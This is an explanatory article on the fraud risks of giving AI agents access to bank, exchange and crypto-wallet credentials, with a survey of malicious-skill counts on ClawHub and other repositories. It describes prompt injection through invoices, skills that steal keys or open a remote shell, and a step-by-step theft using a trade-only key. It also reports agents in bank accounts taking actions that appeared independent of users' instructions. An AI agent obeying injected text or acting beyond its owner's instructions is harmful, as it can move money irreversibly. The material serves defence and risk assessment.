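# Giving AI agents access to bank, payment and trading accounts: fraud risks, scam skills and safeguards

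## What it means to give an AI agent access to money

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks with tools. Some tools search the web or send email, and others move money. During 2026 several brokers and crypto exchanges opened their customers' accounts to agents, and some people have let agents log in to accounts whose providers never agreed to it. The risks differ from those of ordinary online banking, mostly because the program with account access also reads text from strangers and may run their code.

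In an afternoon, a freelancer could set up an AI agent on her laptop to watch her crypto portfolio, sell if a coin falls too far, and pay suppliers' invoices as they come in. The agent would need the private key to her wallet, a secret that lets whoever holds it move everything inside. It would also need an API key, which lets software act on her exchange account, and access to her inbox, where the invoices arrive. To help it trade competently, she might install a trading skill, a downloadable package of instructions that a stranger put on a public site.

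### OpenClaw and the agent loop

The best-known program for an arrangement like hers is OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal, and relies on an outside model such as Claude or GPT. Its name changed quickly from Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that after two months it already had over 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Steinberger then joined OpenAI and announced a foundation to look after the project. Version 2.0 came out at the end of August 2026. OpenClaw is a general assistant, and a crypto wallet is one of many things a user can attach to it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money,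 describes it too narrowly as a framework for agents with crypto wallets.

Agents of this kind work in a loop. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* lists the steps: the software takes in a message, assembles the context, sends it to the model, executes tools and saves the result. The model itself produces only text. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model either writes a reply or requests a tool call, which is a structured note naming a tool and the details to use. The agent software intercepts the note, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step.

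When the freelancer's agent pays an invoice, the model writes a request to run the payment tool with a given amount and recipient, and ordinary software makes the payment. A bank, wallet or broker can refuse the request before any money moves, regardless of what the model wrote.

### What a skill is and what it can reach

A skill is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md, according to OpenClaw's *Skills*. The file gives the skill's name, a short description and instructions in plain language. The folder may also hold supporting files, including scripts. Anthropic's *Skills overview* describes the same format for Claude. The agent software shows the model a short list of available skills, and the model opens a skill's full instructions when a task seems to call for them. The freelancer's trading skill might contain two pages on reading her exchange's prices and a script that places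 orders.

People find skills in repositories, public sites where anyone can publish one. OpenClaw's repository is ClawHub. Willison wrote at the end of January that the OpenClaw community was already sharing thousands of skills there, and added in passing that "yes, they can steal your crypto". Malicious campaigns followed. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, findings published in February 2026 led ClawHub to add automatic screening. Other repositories have done less. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on skills collected from two large community sites in January 2026, three months after skills first appeared in Anthropic's coding agent. The sites already indexed more than 98,000 skills, and neither vetted them.

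A skill is a folder of text, but it can threaten a wallet because of the permissions it gets. A phone app needs permission to open the photo library, while a skill usually faces no such check. Liu and colleagues point out that installing a skill typically gives it the full privileges of the user's own account on the computer, with little scrutiny or confirmation. If the freelancer can open her wallet file, so can a script in her trading skill. Skills are designed this way because the agent is supposed to act as she would, on her files and with her programs, and would be of little use otherwise. The same researchers contrast skills with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside services, where the code runs on a server that somebody else administers.

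One skill they found was presented as a calculator, but its script opened a connection that gave the attacker interactive control of the user's machine. A skill can also do harm without a script, because the agent follows the skill's written instructions.

OpenClaw's developers tell users to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code" and to read them before turning them on. The program offers a sandbox, a walled-off environment where tools can run without reaching the rest of the computer, but the user has to switch it on. When a user stores an API key for a skill, the software places the key in the main process on the computer, outside the sandbox, for the length of the agent's turn. Users can also restrict which skills an agent sees, but according to the documentation, this does not limit what the agent can run from the command line.

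### Prompt injection

The freelancer's inbox is dangerous even if none of the skills she installs is malicious. A language model receives her request, the skill's directions and the email it has just opened as one stream of text, and it can mistake material it was only meant to read for instructions. Suppose an invoice contains a sentence telling the agent to send this month's payments to a new account. A bookkeeper would be suspicious, but a model may treat the sentence as if it came from the owner. This is called prompt injection. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* advises restricting who can message the agent, but warns that injection remains possible even when only the owner can, because web pages, emails, attachments and pasted text can all carry instructions. OpenClaw labels outside text as untrusted, but the model may not treat it that way. Newer models resist these attacks much better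 than older ones, though persistent attackers still get through.

### How the money goes missing

Losses come about in three ways: somebody steals a credential, somebody deceives the agent, or the agent errs with no attacker present.

A thief who has copied a private key, API key or password no longer needs the agent, so how well the agent behaves makes no difference. A scam skill's script can copy these credentials, and so can an infostealer, which is malware that collects passwords, wallet files and keys from a computer and sends them to the thief.

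Something in an email, a web page or a skill can deceive an agent into making a payment itself, without anyone stealing its credentials. To the bank, this can look like any other payment because it comes from the right software with the right key. The malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed divide in much the same way. Some stole credentials with code, others manipulated the agent through its instructions, and skills that did one tended not to do the other.

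An agent can also lose money through simple error. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. People who receive tips have sometimes asked for them, so it can be hard to tell a mistake from a successful scam, but Finder treats the size of the payment as the bot's mistake. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has warned that trading agents can act beyond their authority, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

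A defence against one kind of loss can be useless against another. A more careful model does not protect an owner if a thief already has the key. Locking the key in a vault does not stop a deceived agent, because the agent is authorised to use it. Screening skills does not prevent a misplaced decimal point. A spending cap helps in more cases than most measures, but its protection depends on what enforces it. A thief with the private key can bypass a cap enforced by the agent's own software, while a cap enforced by the wallet itself can still limit the loss.

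### Why money is different

A thief can spend stolen cryptocurrency or pass it on as soon as it arrives. Agents also handle other things that people would hate to lose, but a deleted file often has a backup, and someone who steals a mailbox has to find a buyer or a person to blackmail before they can profit from it.

Whether a payment can be reversed depends on how it was sent. A card company can reverse a disputed purchase, but usually nobody can reverse a confirmed crypto transfer. Mao and colleagues complain that researchers who study language-model security often treat finance as just another application, and so overlook that its transactions can be irreversible. The complaint is fair, because much of the advice on using agents safely assumes that a person can check the agent's actions and correct mistakes afterwards.

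Speed makes that assumption worse. Under x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase started, a web server can answer an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request without any person taking part. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by late September agents were transacting on Robinhood, a US broker, nearly 30 million times a day, and that a little over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them. That is roughly 200 transactions a day per account, so the figure may well include requests for data as well as completed trades. Even a tenth of that would be more than most owners could check one at a time.

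### Four levels of autonomy

How much of this an owner is exposed to depends partly on how much the agent may do alone. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- **Level 0, advisory.** The agent analyses data and makes recommendations. People take every action.
- **Level 1, supervised.** The agent carries out types of transaction that a person has approved in advance, within strict limits. A person approves any exception.
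- **Level 2, delegated.** The agent carries out a broad range of transactions within a policy, and a person reviews them from time to time.
- **Level 3, fully autonomous.** The agent manages a portfolio or a financial operation. People set goals and constraints, and nobody oversees single transactions.

Agents that prepare each payment and wait for a person to press "confirm" are very common, but they have no obvious place on this scale. They do more than advise, yet have no standing permission to execute anything. Mao and colleagues call such tools co-pilots and exclude them from their definition of an autonomous financial agent, which must be able to transact without approval each time. They concentrate on Levels 2 and 3, where they see new kinds of risk.

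The levels describe what the owner has told the agent to do, but the agent's credential may allow much more. The freelancer probably thinks of her agent as Level 1 because it pays invoices and sells under a condition she chose. But it holds her private key, so if someone deceives the agent by email, or a skill copies the key, she could lose everything in the wallet regardless of her instructions. The credential's permissions are therefore a better guide to the worst case than the level.

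### What people can connect in late 2026

Crypto exchanges and newer brokers have gone furthest in giving agents access to accounts. Coinbase let users connect an agent to their exchange accounts in June, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026). The News International adds that assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can trade and pay there within limits the user sets. In May, Robinhood introduced a connection for technical users who bring their own agents. In late September it started giving all of its roughly 29 million customers a built-in agent that runs on OpenAI or Anthropic models and takes orders in plain English, including orders to run a strategy overnight. Roberts reports that the agent gets a separate trading account and that users can limit how much it trades at a time and require it to ask before each transaction. Because requiring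 approval is optional, the agent may have much more autonomy for some customers than for others.

In October, Interactive Brokers (2026) announced that eligible clients could authorise a connected AI to monitor more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds and to submit trades on criteria the client defines. The AI does not need approval for each trade (Bulusu, 2026, *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*). In Germany, customers of the broker Scalable Capital can have Claude or ChatGPT place trades and set up savings plans (Hong, 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*). The Japanese broker Monex has been more cautious. Its service lets the same two assistants view a customer's account information (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *マネックス証券、主要証券初となる「MONEX MCP Server」提供開始 ChatGPTやClaudeと口座連携*).

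The big American banks have mostly refused to let outside AI agents act for customers. JPMorgan Chase blocks them from acting for retail customers, and Citigroup and Bank of America have imposed similar limits (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). The broker Charles Schwab allows some access. It blocks agents that try to log in as the client, which its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said may happen 30 to 50 times a week with a particular agent. It lets models connect through channels it controls, and some clients trade that way, but the models are not allowed to move money.

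Wurster also told financial advisers that few clients seem interested in giving an agent their credentials. Robinhood's numbers don't really contradict this, since its 150,000 agent accounts equal about half a percent of its customers. However, customers opened those accounts with the technical version, before Robinhood offered an agent to everyone else.

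## Choosing which account to connect and with what credential

The credential limits how much an owner can lose, so it deserves more thought than the choice of agent. The freelancer's private key is the most dangerous item in the table below, and she could do most of what she wants with credentials that allow less.

| Credential | What the agent can do | What a thief who copies it gets | Can anyone reverse a transfer? | How the owner revokes it |
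|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's login in a browser | Nearly everything the owner can do online | The same, if the thief also gets past the security codes | Sometimes: the bank may recall or refund a payment | Change the password and sign out every device |
| Open-banking or aggregator token | Read balances and transactions; in some countries, start payments | The owner's financial history, rarely money | A read-only token moves no money | Disconnect the app at the bank or aggregator |
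| Exchange API key | Read, trade or withdraw, as the owner chose | The same permissions | Rarely, for trades or crypto withdrawals | Delete the key at the exchange |
| Private key or seed phrase | Move everything in the wallet | Everything, for as long as the wallet holds money | Almost never | Impossible: the owner must move the money to a new wallet |
| Agent wallet | Pay within the owner's rules | Whatever the rules let through | Almost never | Remove the agent's access, or empty the wallet |
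| Virtual or tokenised card | Pay merchants up to a limit | What remains of the limit, often at one merchant only | Often, through a card dispute | Cancel the card in the issuer's app |
| Broker's agent interface | View the account and place trades, usually without withdrawals | The same, until the connection expires | Rarely, for completed trades | Disconnect the agent at the broker |

### Bank logins and read-only tokens

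The quickest way to connect an agent to a bank is to give it the username and password, or to let it work in a browser where the owner has already logged in. The bank's website then gives the agent the same access as the owner. The agent can pay bills, add a new payee, and change the phone number where the bank sends security codes. Few owners want an agent to have all of that access, but a password gives them no way to limit it.

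A security code at login doesn't stop an agent if the owner enters the code and then hands over the browser. Websites keep a visitor logged in by storing a small file, called a session cookie, in the browser. Malware known as infostealers collects these files, and a thief who copies one that is still active may need neither the password nor the code. A bank offers better protection if it requires a new code before paying a new recipient, provided the agent can't read the owner's text messages or email.

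The password may also end up with the company that runs the agent. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent Meta had just launched, from its marketplace. According to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Amazon did so because Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials.

Open banking lets customers choose to share account data without handing over their passwords. The customer picks her bank from a list, logs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a token, a string that carries only that permission. An aggregator, a company that links apps to many banks, usually handles the exchange. Hong (2026) reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that Muse users can share their balances, transactions, investments and mortgage details through the aggregator Plaid.

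Plaid has also worked with Sierra, a maker of customer-service agents, so that an agent can ask to connect a bank account during a conversation (PYMNTS, *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts*, 2026). A scammer's chatbot could make the same request, so an account owner should check that the page asking for her password belongs to her bank.

In the United States, connections of this kind mostly read data. In Britain and the European Union, licensed firms can also start payments through them, normally with the customer's approval each time. A thief with a read-only token cannot take money directly, but he can see the owner's bank, balance and payees, which would help him pose as the bank's fraud department on the phone.

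### Settings on an exchange key

A customer creates API keys in the exchange's settings and chooses permissions for each one. Large exchanges generally have separate permissions for reading, trading and withdrawing, though the names vary. An agent that reports on a portfolio needs only read permission, while one that sells when a price falls also needs permission to trade. Hardly any household task requires withdrawals, so the customer should leave that permission off.

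Exchanges may also offer permissions to move money between a customer's own accounts and to trade with borrowed money (on margin). Both should normally stay off too. Borrowing lets an agent or a thief lose the balance much faster, and on some products the customer can end up owing more than she deposited.

Many exchanges also let the customer restrict a key to chosen IP addresses, and refuse requests from anywhere else. This works well when the agent runs on a rented server with a fixed address. A home connection's address may change, and the agent then stops working until the owner updates the list, which tempts people to turn the restriction off. The restriction stops a thief who has copied the key to his own computer, but not a scam skill that uses the key from the owner's computer, because those requests come from a permitted address.

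A sub-account is a separate balance under the same customer, with its own keys. If the freelancer moves $2,000 into one and gives the agent a key to that sub-account alone, neither the agent nor a thief with the key can trade the rest of her holdings. The limit fails if the key can also transfer money from the main account, so she should check that permission first. She should also make a separate key for each agent or service, so that she can delete a suspect key without disconnecting the others.

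### How a key that cannot withdraw still loses money

A thief who obtains a trade-only key can move the owner's money to his own account on the same exchange by making the owner's account lose money in trades with his. Owners often treat these keys as safe because they can't be used to withdraw money from the exchange.

Suppose a little-traded coin normally costs 10 cents. The thief buys 2,000 of them for $200 and offers them for sale at $1 each. He then uses the stolen key to make the owner's account buy all 2,000 at that price. The owner has spent $2,000 on coins worth $200, and the thief has made $1,800 before fees. He withdraws the money from his own account with his own credentials, so the stolen key doesn't need withdrawal permission.

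Thieves tried this on customers of the exchange Binance in March 2018. By Binance's account, they had phished customers' logins over a long period and created trading keys on the accounts. Within two minutes, they used those keys to buy a minor coin called Viacoin at soaring prices, while selling at the peak from 31 accounts they had stocked with the coin. Binance's automatic checks halted withdrawals before the money got out. The price spike made the attack easy to spot, and a patient thief who took a few hundred dollars from each account might attract less attention.

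Some exchanges let a customer restrict a key to chosen trading pairs. If those pairs are heavily traded, such as bitcoin against the dollar, a thief who has the key will find it much harder to push the price far from its normal level. The thief can still waste the customer's money on fees by trading back and forth. An agent can also do this if someone deceives it or its strategy is bad, so the balance in the sub-account matters more than any setting on the key.

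### Wallets, cards and brokers

A private key has no settings. A seed phrase, a list of usually 12 or 24 words, is riskier to share because wallet software can use it to regenerate every private key in a wallet, including keys to accounts the owner has forgotten. Neither expires, and an owner who suspects that someone has a copy cannot cancel it. She can only move the money before that person does. An agent that must pay in crypto should instead get a new wallet with a small balance.

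Agent wallets add spending rules to that small balance and refuse payments that break them. The agent holds a credential that can spend within the rules, and the owner holds another that can change them. The protection depends on keeping the two apart, because if both are on the same laptop, an infostealer may copy both and let the thief change the rules.

Crypto has more ways to connect an agent than banking does. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a bank must identify its customer, screen for money laundering and settle who is liable before software can act as a counterparty. On a blockchain, software can control an address and transact without a bank account. Gong adds that this does not make crypto safer, and for an ordinary owner it mostly makes things worse, because there is no bank to refund a theft.

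Cards are better suited to shopping. A virtual card is a separate card number issued for a particular use. A single-use card closes after one payment, so a number stolen after that can't be used again. A tokenised card replaces the real number with a substitute that typically works only on one device or at one merchant. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of global banks warned in September that shopping agents could expose customers' card details and weaken payment security. Merchants also lose card numbers. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records.

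A broker's agent interface works much like a trade-only exchange key whose permissions are already set. At the German broker Scalable Capital, users had to approve trades, and the AI assistants couldn't make payments or withdraw money.

### What an owner with $20,000 could lose

Suppose an owner has $20,000 and a thief copies whatever credential her agent holds. She notices nothing for 30 days, and the bank doesn't block or refund anything. The bank login gives access to the whole $20,000 but not to an overdraft or credit line. The exchange key can trade only with the money in its $2,000 sub-account and can't be used to borrow or transfer in more. The wallet enforces its own cap and always holds enough money to cover it, and the card issuer enforces the card's limit.

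| Access | Largest direct loss | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Full login | $20,000 | The thief transfers the whole balance |
| Trade-only key, $2,000 sub-account | $2,000 | The thief trades against his own account at absurd prices |
| Wallet capped at $50 a day | $1,500 | 30 days at $50 |
| $100 single-use card | $100 | One payment |
| Read-only token | $0 | The token cannot move money |

An owner who set up all four limited connections would risk $3,600 in total, or 18% of her money, while a full login would put all of it at risk.

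The wallet's result depends heavily on the 30 days. She would lose at most $350 if she checked it weekly, but if she never looked, the thief would pass $2,000 after 40 days. She could also keep only $300 in the wallet and top it up by hand, which limits the loss to $300 until she next adds money. That takes less discipline than weekly checks, and people who delegate payments to an agent probably don't want to check them.

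Watching the account helps much less if a thief gets the login, because he can empty the account in an afternoon. A bank's transfer limit might slow him down. With a limit of $5,000 a day, he would need four days.

These are the largest possible losses before any refund, and the chance of a refund differs between the rows. For example, RBC, a Canadian bank, guarantees in *Always Practice Safe Banking* to reimburse customers who can show that they were victims of fraud or trickery, if they report it immediately and help with the investigation. An owner who gave her agent the password may find this harder to show, and a crypto wallet has no such guarantee. If the $20,000 were in a wallet and the agent held its private key, the owner could lose as much as with the full login, with less chance of getting any of it back.

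### Agents inside bank accounts

Many people have chosen the full login anyway. In October 2026, Engadget and others carried an Axios story about unauthorised AI agents in American bank accounts. The story, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that major banks were detecting these outside agents, and that some agents had attempted actions that appeared independent of the user's instructions or had contacted call centres.

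Mills explains that "unauthorised" access generally means the customer gave the agent permission and a login, but the bank had not agreed. She told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that many cases would simply be customers giving a username or password to an agent the bank hadn't vetted, against its terms of service. Customers who do this breach their contract with the bank and perhaps take a foolish risk, but the agent has not broken into the account.

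The evidence for agents acting on their own is weaker. Mills does not say how many cases there were or how much anyone lost, and her sources described actions that only *appeared* independent. Morgan Stanley has started blocking outside agents, but its spokesperson told her that the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

Most worryingly, her sources admitted that many banks cannot tell whether the user directed an agent's activity. One executive said their bank struggles to distinguish one agent from another, or an agent that a customer authorised from one that gained access by itself. This seems a good reason to refuse agents that use customers' passwords. Software logging in to an account has long been a sign of theft. If thousands of honest customers use software to log in, that sign becomes much less useful for protecting all customers, including those who have never used an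 agent.

### The banks' response

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, summed up the policy on an earnings call on 13 October. "You don't want rogue agents," he told investors, adding that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for clients and the bank. Hong places his warning in the context of recent incidents in which agents got into systems without permission, including a Medicare statistics service. Those incidents show that agents can enter systems nobody sent them to, but they did not involve customers' bank accounts. Dimon's phrase also covers three quite different problems: agents that have been hijacked, agents that disobey instructions, and agents that obey but that the bank has not vetted.

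JPMorgan turns away agents that use customers' banking credentials but supports data sharing through open-banking providers, a spokesperson told Hong. Citigroup has the same policy, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is limiting agents while it works out who is ultimately liable for payments that an AI authorises. Charles Schwab keeps turning away the agent Muse, according to *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026).

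Canada's largest bank, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), followed two weeks after Dimon. PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that on 27 October RBC told customers it would block third-party personal agents from direct access to online banking and its other digital properties, because of concerns about fraud and consumer harm. In a memo that Bloomberg obtained and 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026) summarised, two senior executives told staff they had concluded after a full security review that such agents could create unacceptable risks for clients, including actions beyond what customers expect, and exposure to legal liability.

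RBC's spokesperson conceded that the ban might disappoint the small portion of clients who use these tools. BMO said it also bars agents from entering its digital properties or carrying out transactions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reports that CIBC blocks agents too, and TD announced a similar policy on 4 November (Forster, 2026, *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking*).

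### The case against blocking

Critics point out that banks profit from customers who leave their money in low-interest accounts. *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (The Business Index newsletter, 2026) questions whether Dimon's warning is meant to protect the public or the banks. It cites a McKinsey estimate that £700 billion could leave such accounts in Britain.

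US figures lend the suspicion some support. Albu reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could automatically sweep household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, compared with 0.1% for the average US checking account. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The economist feared that agents would erode the cheap deposits that banks use to fund their lending. Lenders have raised the same outflows with regulators, so fraud is evidently not their only concern. JPMorgan is also building its own cash sweep.

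The owner with $20,000 would earn $640 more a year at 3.3% than at 0.1%. She can get most of that by opening a savings account and making one transfer herself. An agent could also watch rates and move the money again when they change, but she would have to value that highly to justify giving the agent her password.

The other objection concerns customers' rights to their own data. US law has entitled bank customers to electronic access to their account information since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and banks went to court in 2024 over the regulator's detailed rule. JPMorgan fought Plaid over access in 2025, and Plaid now pays under the agreement they reached. PYMNTS reported that the bank had found only 13% of data requests came from customers making transactions. If an aggregator has to pay for every connection, somebody has to cover the cost, and a bank that sets the price has some power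 over which rivals can afford to serve its customers.

However, a right to see data does not obviously include a right to have software move money. Where banks still allow read-only sharing, as JPMorgan and Citigroup do, blocking logins leaves most of the data right intact. The block does more harm in Canada, where open banking is still taking shape slowly (Global News, *Open banking a risk, and opportunity for big banks*). A Canadian who loses the login route may have no official alternative. Financial services lawyers say that the growing use of agents in transactions could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation (Law360, *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*).

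Even critics tend to favor limited access. TechRadar's opinion piece *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* expresses concern about agents in bank accounts, but also hope that banks will stop short of a full ban. Several bank executives told Mills that they would need a middle ground because customers will want these tools.

Meta and Sierra are working on a standard called Poppy, through which a personal agent would identify itself and obtain the customer's permission. This would help banks tell agents apart, provided that dishonest agents couldn't imitate honest ones. A bank could also issue a token that moves money only between accounts in the customer's own name. This would allow the cash sweep that competition advocates want, and a thief who obtained the token could steal very little with it. Banks that refuse even this would find it harder to justify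 the refusal as fraud prevention.

Some owners don't have to wait, because Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* reports that smaller US banks are already doing so. An owner considering a switch should ask what credential the agent will hold, whether the agent can pay someone new, and how quickly she can cancel the credential. If the agent will use her ordinary password, she has the bank's consent but could still lose $20,000.

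## How common scam skills are in public repositories

Estimates of the share of skills in public repositories that are malicious range from about 0.2% to 17%. Researchers looked at different repositories in different weeks and used different criteria for what to count. They counted all malicious skills, including those that spy on people or tamper with the agent without taking anyone's money, so scam skills are only part of each total.

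### ClawHub in early February 2026

Most of the well-known figures describe the same burst of uploads to ClawHub. *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), by OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious software packages, listed 386 malicious skills that seven accounts uploaded around the start of February. One account uploaded 354 of them. OpenSourceMalware described the skills as crypto trading tools, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* repeated this. But according to OpenSourceMalware's own breakdown, the main account made dozens of near copies from about 13 templates, and only about half of the copies had anything to do with crypto. The rest posed as tools such as YouTube utilities, stock-price lookups and updaters. OpenSourceMalware did not say how many skills it had checked, so the percentage that were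 malicious can't be calculated from its count.

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to help and validated every finding himself. Koi found 341 malicious skills (11.9%) and traced 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, which lowered the share to about 7.7%.

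The antivirus company Bitdefender reported in *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* that 17% of the skills analysed in the first week of February behaved maliciously, but it did not disclose how many were analysed. This is the highest of these estimates and the hardest to check.

The largest raw count, 1,184 malicious packages, comes from the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. Its *ClawHavoc* attributes the packages to 12 accounts, and 677 of them to the account that led OpenSourceMalware's list. The total covers all the malicious packages Antiy found in ClawHub's history up to 5 February, including those the site had already removed. ClawHub had 3,498 skills left after the removals.

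Two other studies got much lower figures from largely the same material. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues for the security company Snyk, scanned a historical copy of ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on another site, skills.sh. It confirmed 76 of 3,984 skills (1.9%) as malicious. *ClawdPwned*, an audit for the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared 2,556 skills with a standard list of security risks in language-model software and classed 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious.

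| Study | Date (2026) | Repository | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Basis for the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | To 3 February | ClawHub | Not given | 386 | Unknown | Shared servers and near-identical lures |
| Koi | 1 February | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Full audit, each finding validated by a researcher |
| Koi, update | 16 February | ClawHub | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% | Continued scanning |
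| Bitdefender | First week of February | ClawHub | Not given | Not given | About 17% | "Malicious behavior" |
| Antiy | To 5 February | ClawHub, with removed packages | Not given | 1,184 packages | Unknown | Packages that install malware, open a backdoor or steal data |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | To 3 February | ClawHub history, plus 100 from skills.sh | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Automatic flags confirmed by hand |
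| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | ClawHub | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | "Likely malicious" against a list of risks |
| Liu and colleagues | January | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Suspicious skills run in isolation, then reviewed by two people |

### Why the percentages differ so much

One busy uploader can change the rate for a whole repository. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the rate Liu and colleagues found on two other sites. In Antiy's count, two accounts were responsible for 90% of the packages.

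Counting the copies helps measure the danger to visitors at the time. Someone who searched ClawHub for a wallet tracker that weekend would have found about two dozen fakes. But the count is little help in estimating how many criminals were at work or what a visitor would find a month later.

The counts also depend on when they were made. Before the mass upload began on 31 January, OpenSourceMalware knew of only 28 malicious skills. A few days after it began, ClawHub was deleting them by the hundred. Antiy's figure of 1,184 is a historical total, so it is easy to misuse. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, repeats it as "roughly 20% of listed skills", although ClawHub had already removed most of those packages when Antiy published its count.

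Antiy may also have counted different versions of the same skill as separate packages. It attributes 677 packages to the main account, where OpenSourceMalware found 354 skills, and 390 to a second account, where Bitdefender found 199. Both of Antiy's figures are a little under twice the other team's, though later uploads could also explain the difference.

The gap between the 341 malicious skills Koi reported and the 76 that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed is harder to explain, because both teams studied ClawHub within days of each other. Removals can't be the main reason, since Beurer-Kellner's team used a historical copy. Perhaps that copy missed much of the weekend's upload. The team may also have required stronger evidence than Koi did. Their scanners put at least one critical flag on 534 skills, or 13.4%, which is close to Koi's rate, but they reported as malicious only those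 they confirmed by hand. They acknowledge that 76 is an undercount.

Definitions matter most in borderline cases. One of the 49 skills in *ClawdPwned*, "buy-anything", collects full card details and makes purchases on its own. It could be a scam or a reckless attempt at a genuine shopping tool, and two careful reviewers might well disagree about which.

### What happened when researchers ran the skills

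Liu and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate skills that look suspicious from skills that do harm. They began with 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index skills posted on GitHub. Software searched every skill for 14 patterns known from earlier attacks, such as collecting passwords or downloading and running outside code. A language model also checked the instructions for hidden or manipulative commands. These checks flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%.

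The researchers then ran each of the 4,287 skills several times, with a limit of 60 seconds, in isolated containers that held fake passwords and keys. They recorded which files each skill opened and what it sent over the internet, and found that 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers separately reviewed each of the 762 and called a skill malicious only if both thought this at least probable. They judged 157 to be malicious, or about one skill in every 630. The sites later removed all 157.

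Liu and colleagues' pattern search flagged 4.4% of skills, but they confirmed only 0.16% as malicious, about one in 27 of those flagged. An earlier study they cite stopped at flagging and counted 26.1% of skills as potentially risky. Legitimate skills are often flagged because they can behave much like malicious ones. For example, a skill that fetches share prices may have to read a secret key from the user's settings and send it to a website, much as a thief's script does. Scanners also flag example commands in a skill's documentation.

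The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed and judged 93.2% to be "dormant malware", with triggers that a 60-second test had not set off. If that rate held for all 4,130, the two sites would have had around 4,000 malicious skills, or about 4% of their total.

The higher figure is doubtful for two reasons. First, nobody saw the dormant skills do any harm, and legitimate software also contains code that runs only under certain conditions. Second, the recheck is hard to square with another of the paper's findings. Of the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously, the reviewers did not confirm 605 as malicious, and they describe most of those as harmless tools. Those tools alone would make up at least 7% of the unconfirmed skills, yet the reviewers classed only 4.9% as legitimate in the recheck. The difference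 could be due to chance, but it suggests that they were more willing to call a skill malware the second time. The true rate is probably above 0.16%, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

Copies also raised the confirmed rate on these sites. A single actor was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, which each impersonated a different brand but shared 26 identical lines of text. Without those 85 skills, the confirmed rate is 0.07%.

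### Counts from later in the year

Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that many openly malicious skills had disappeared from ClawHub by April, after screening began, but that better-disguised ones remained. Unit 42 found five malicious skills between February and May that the screening had not blocked.

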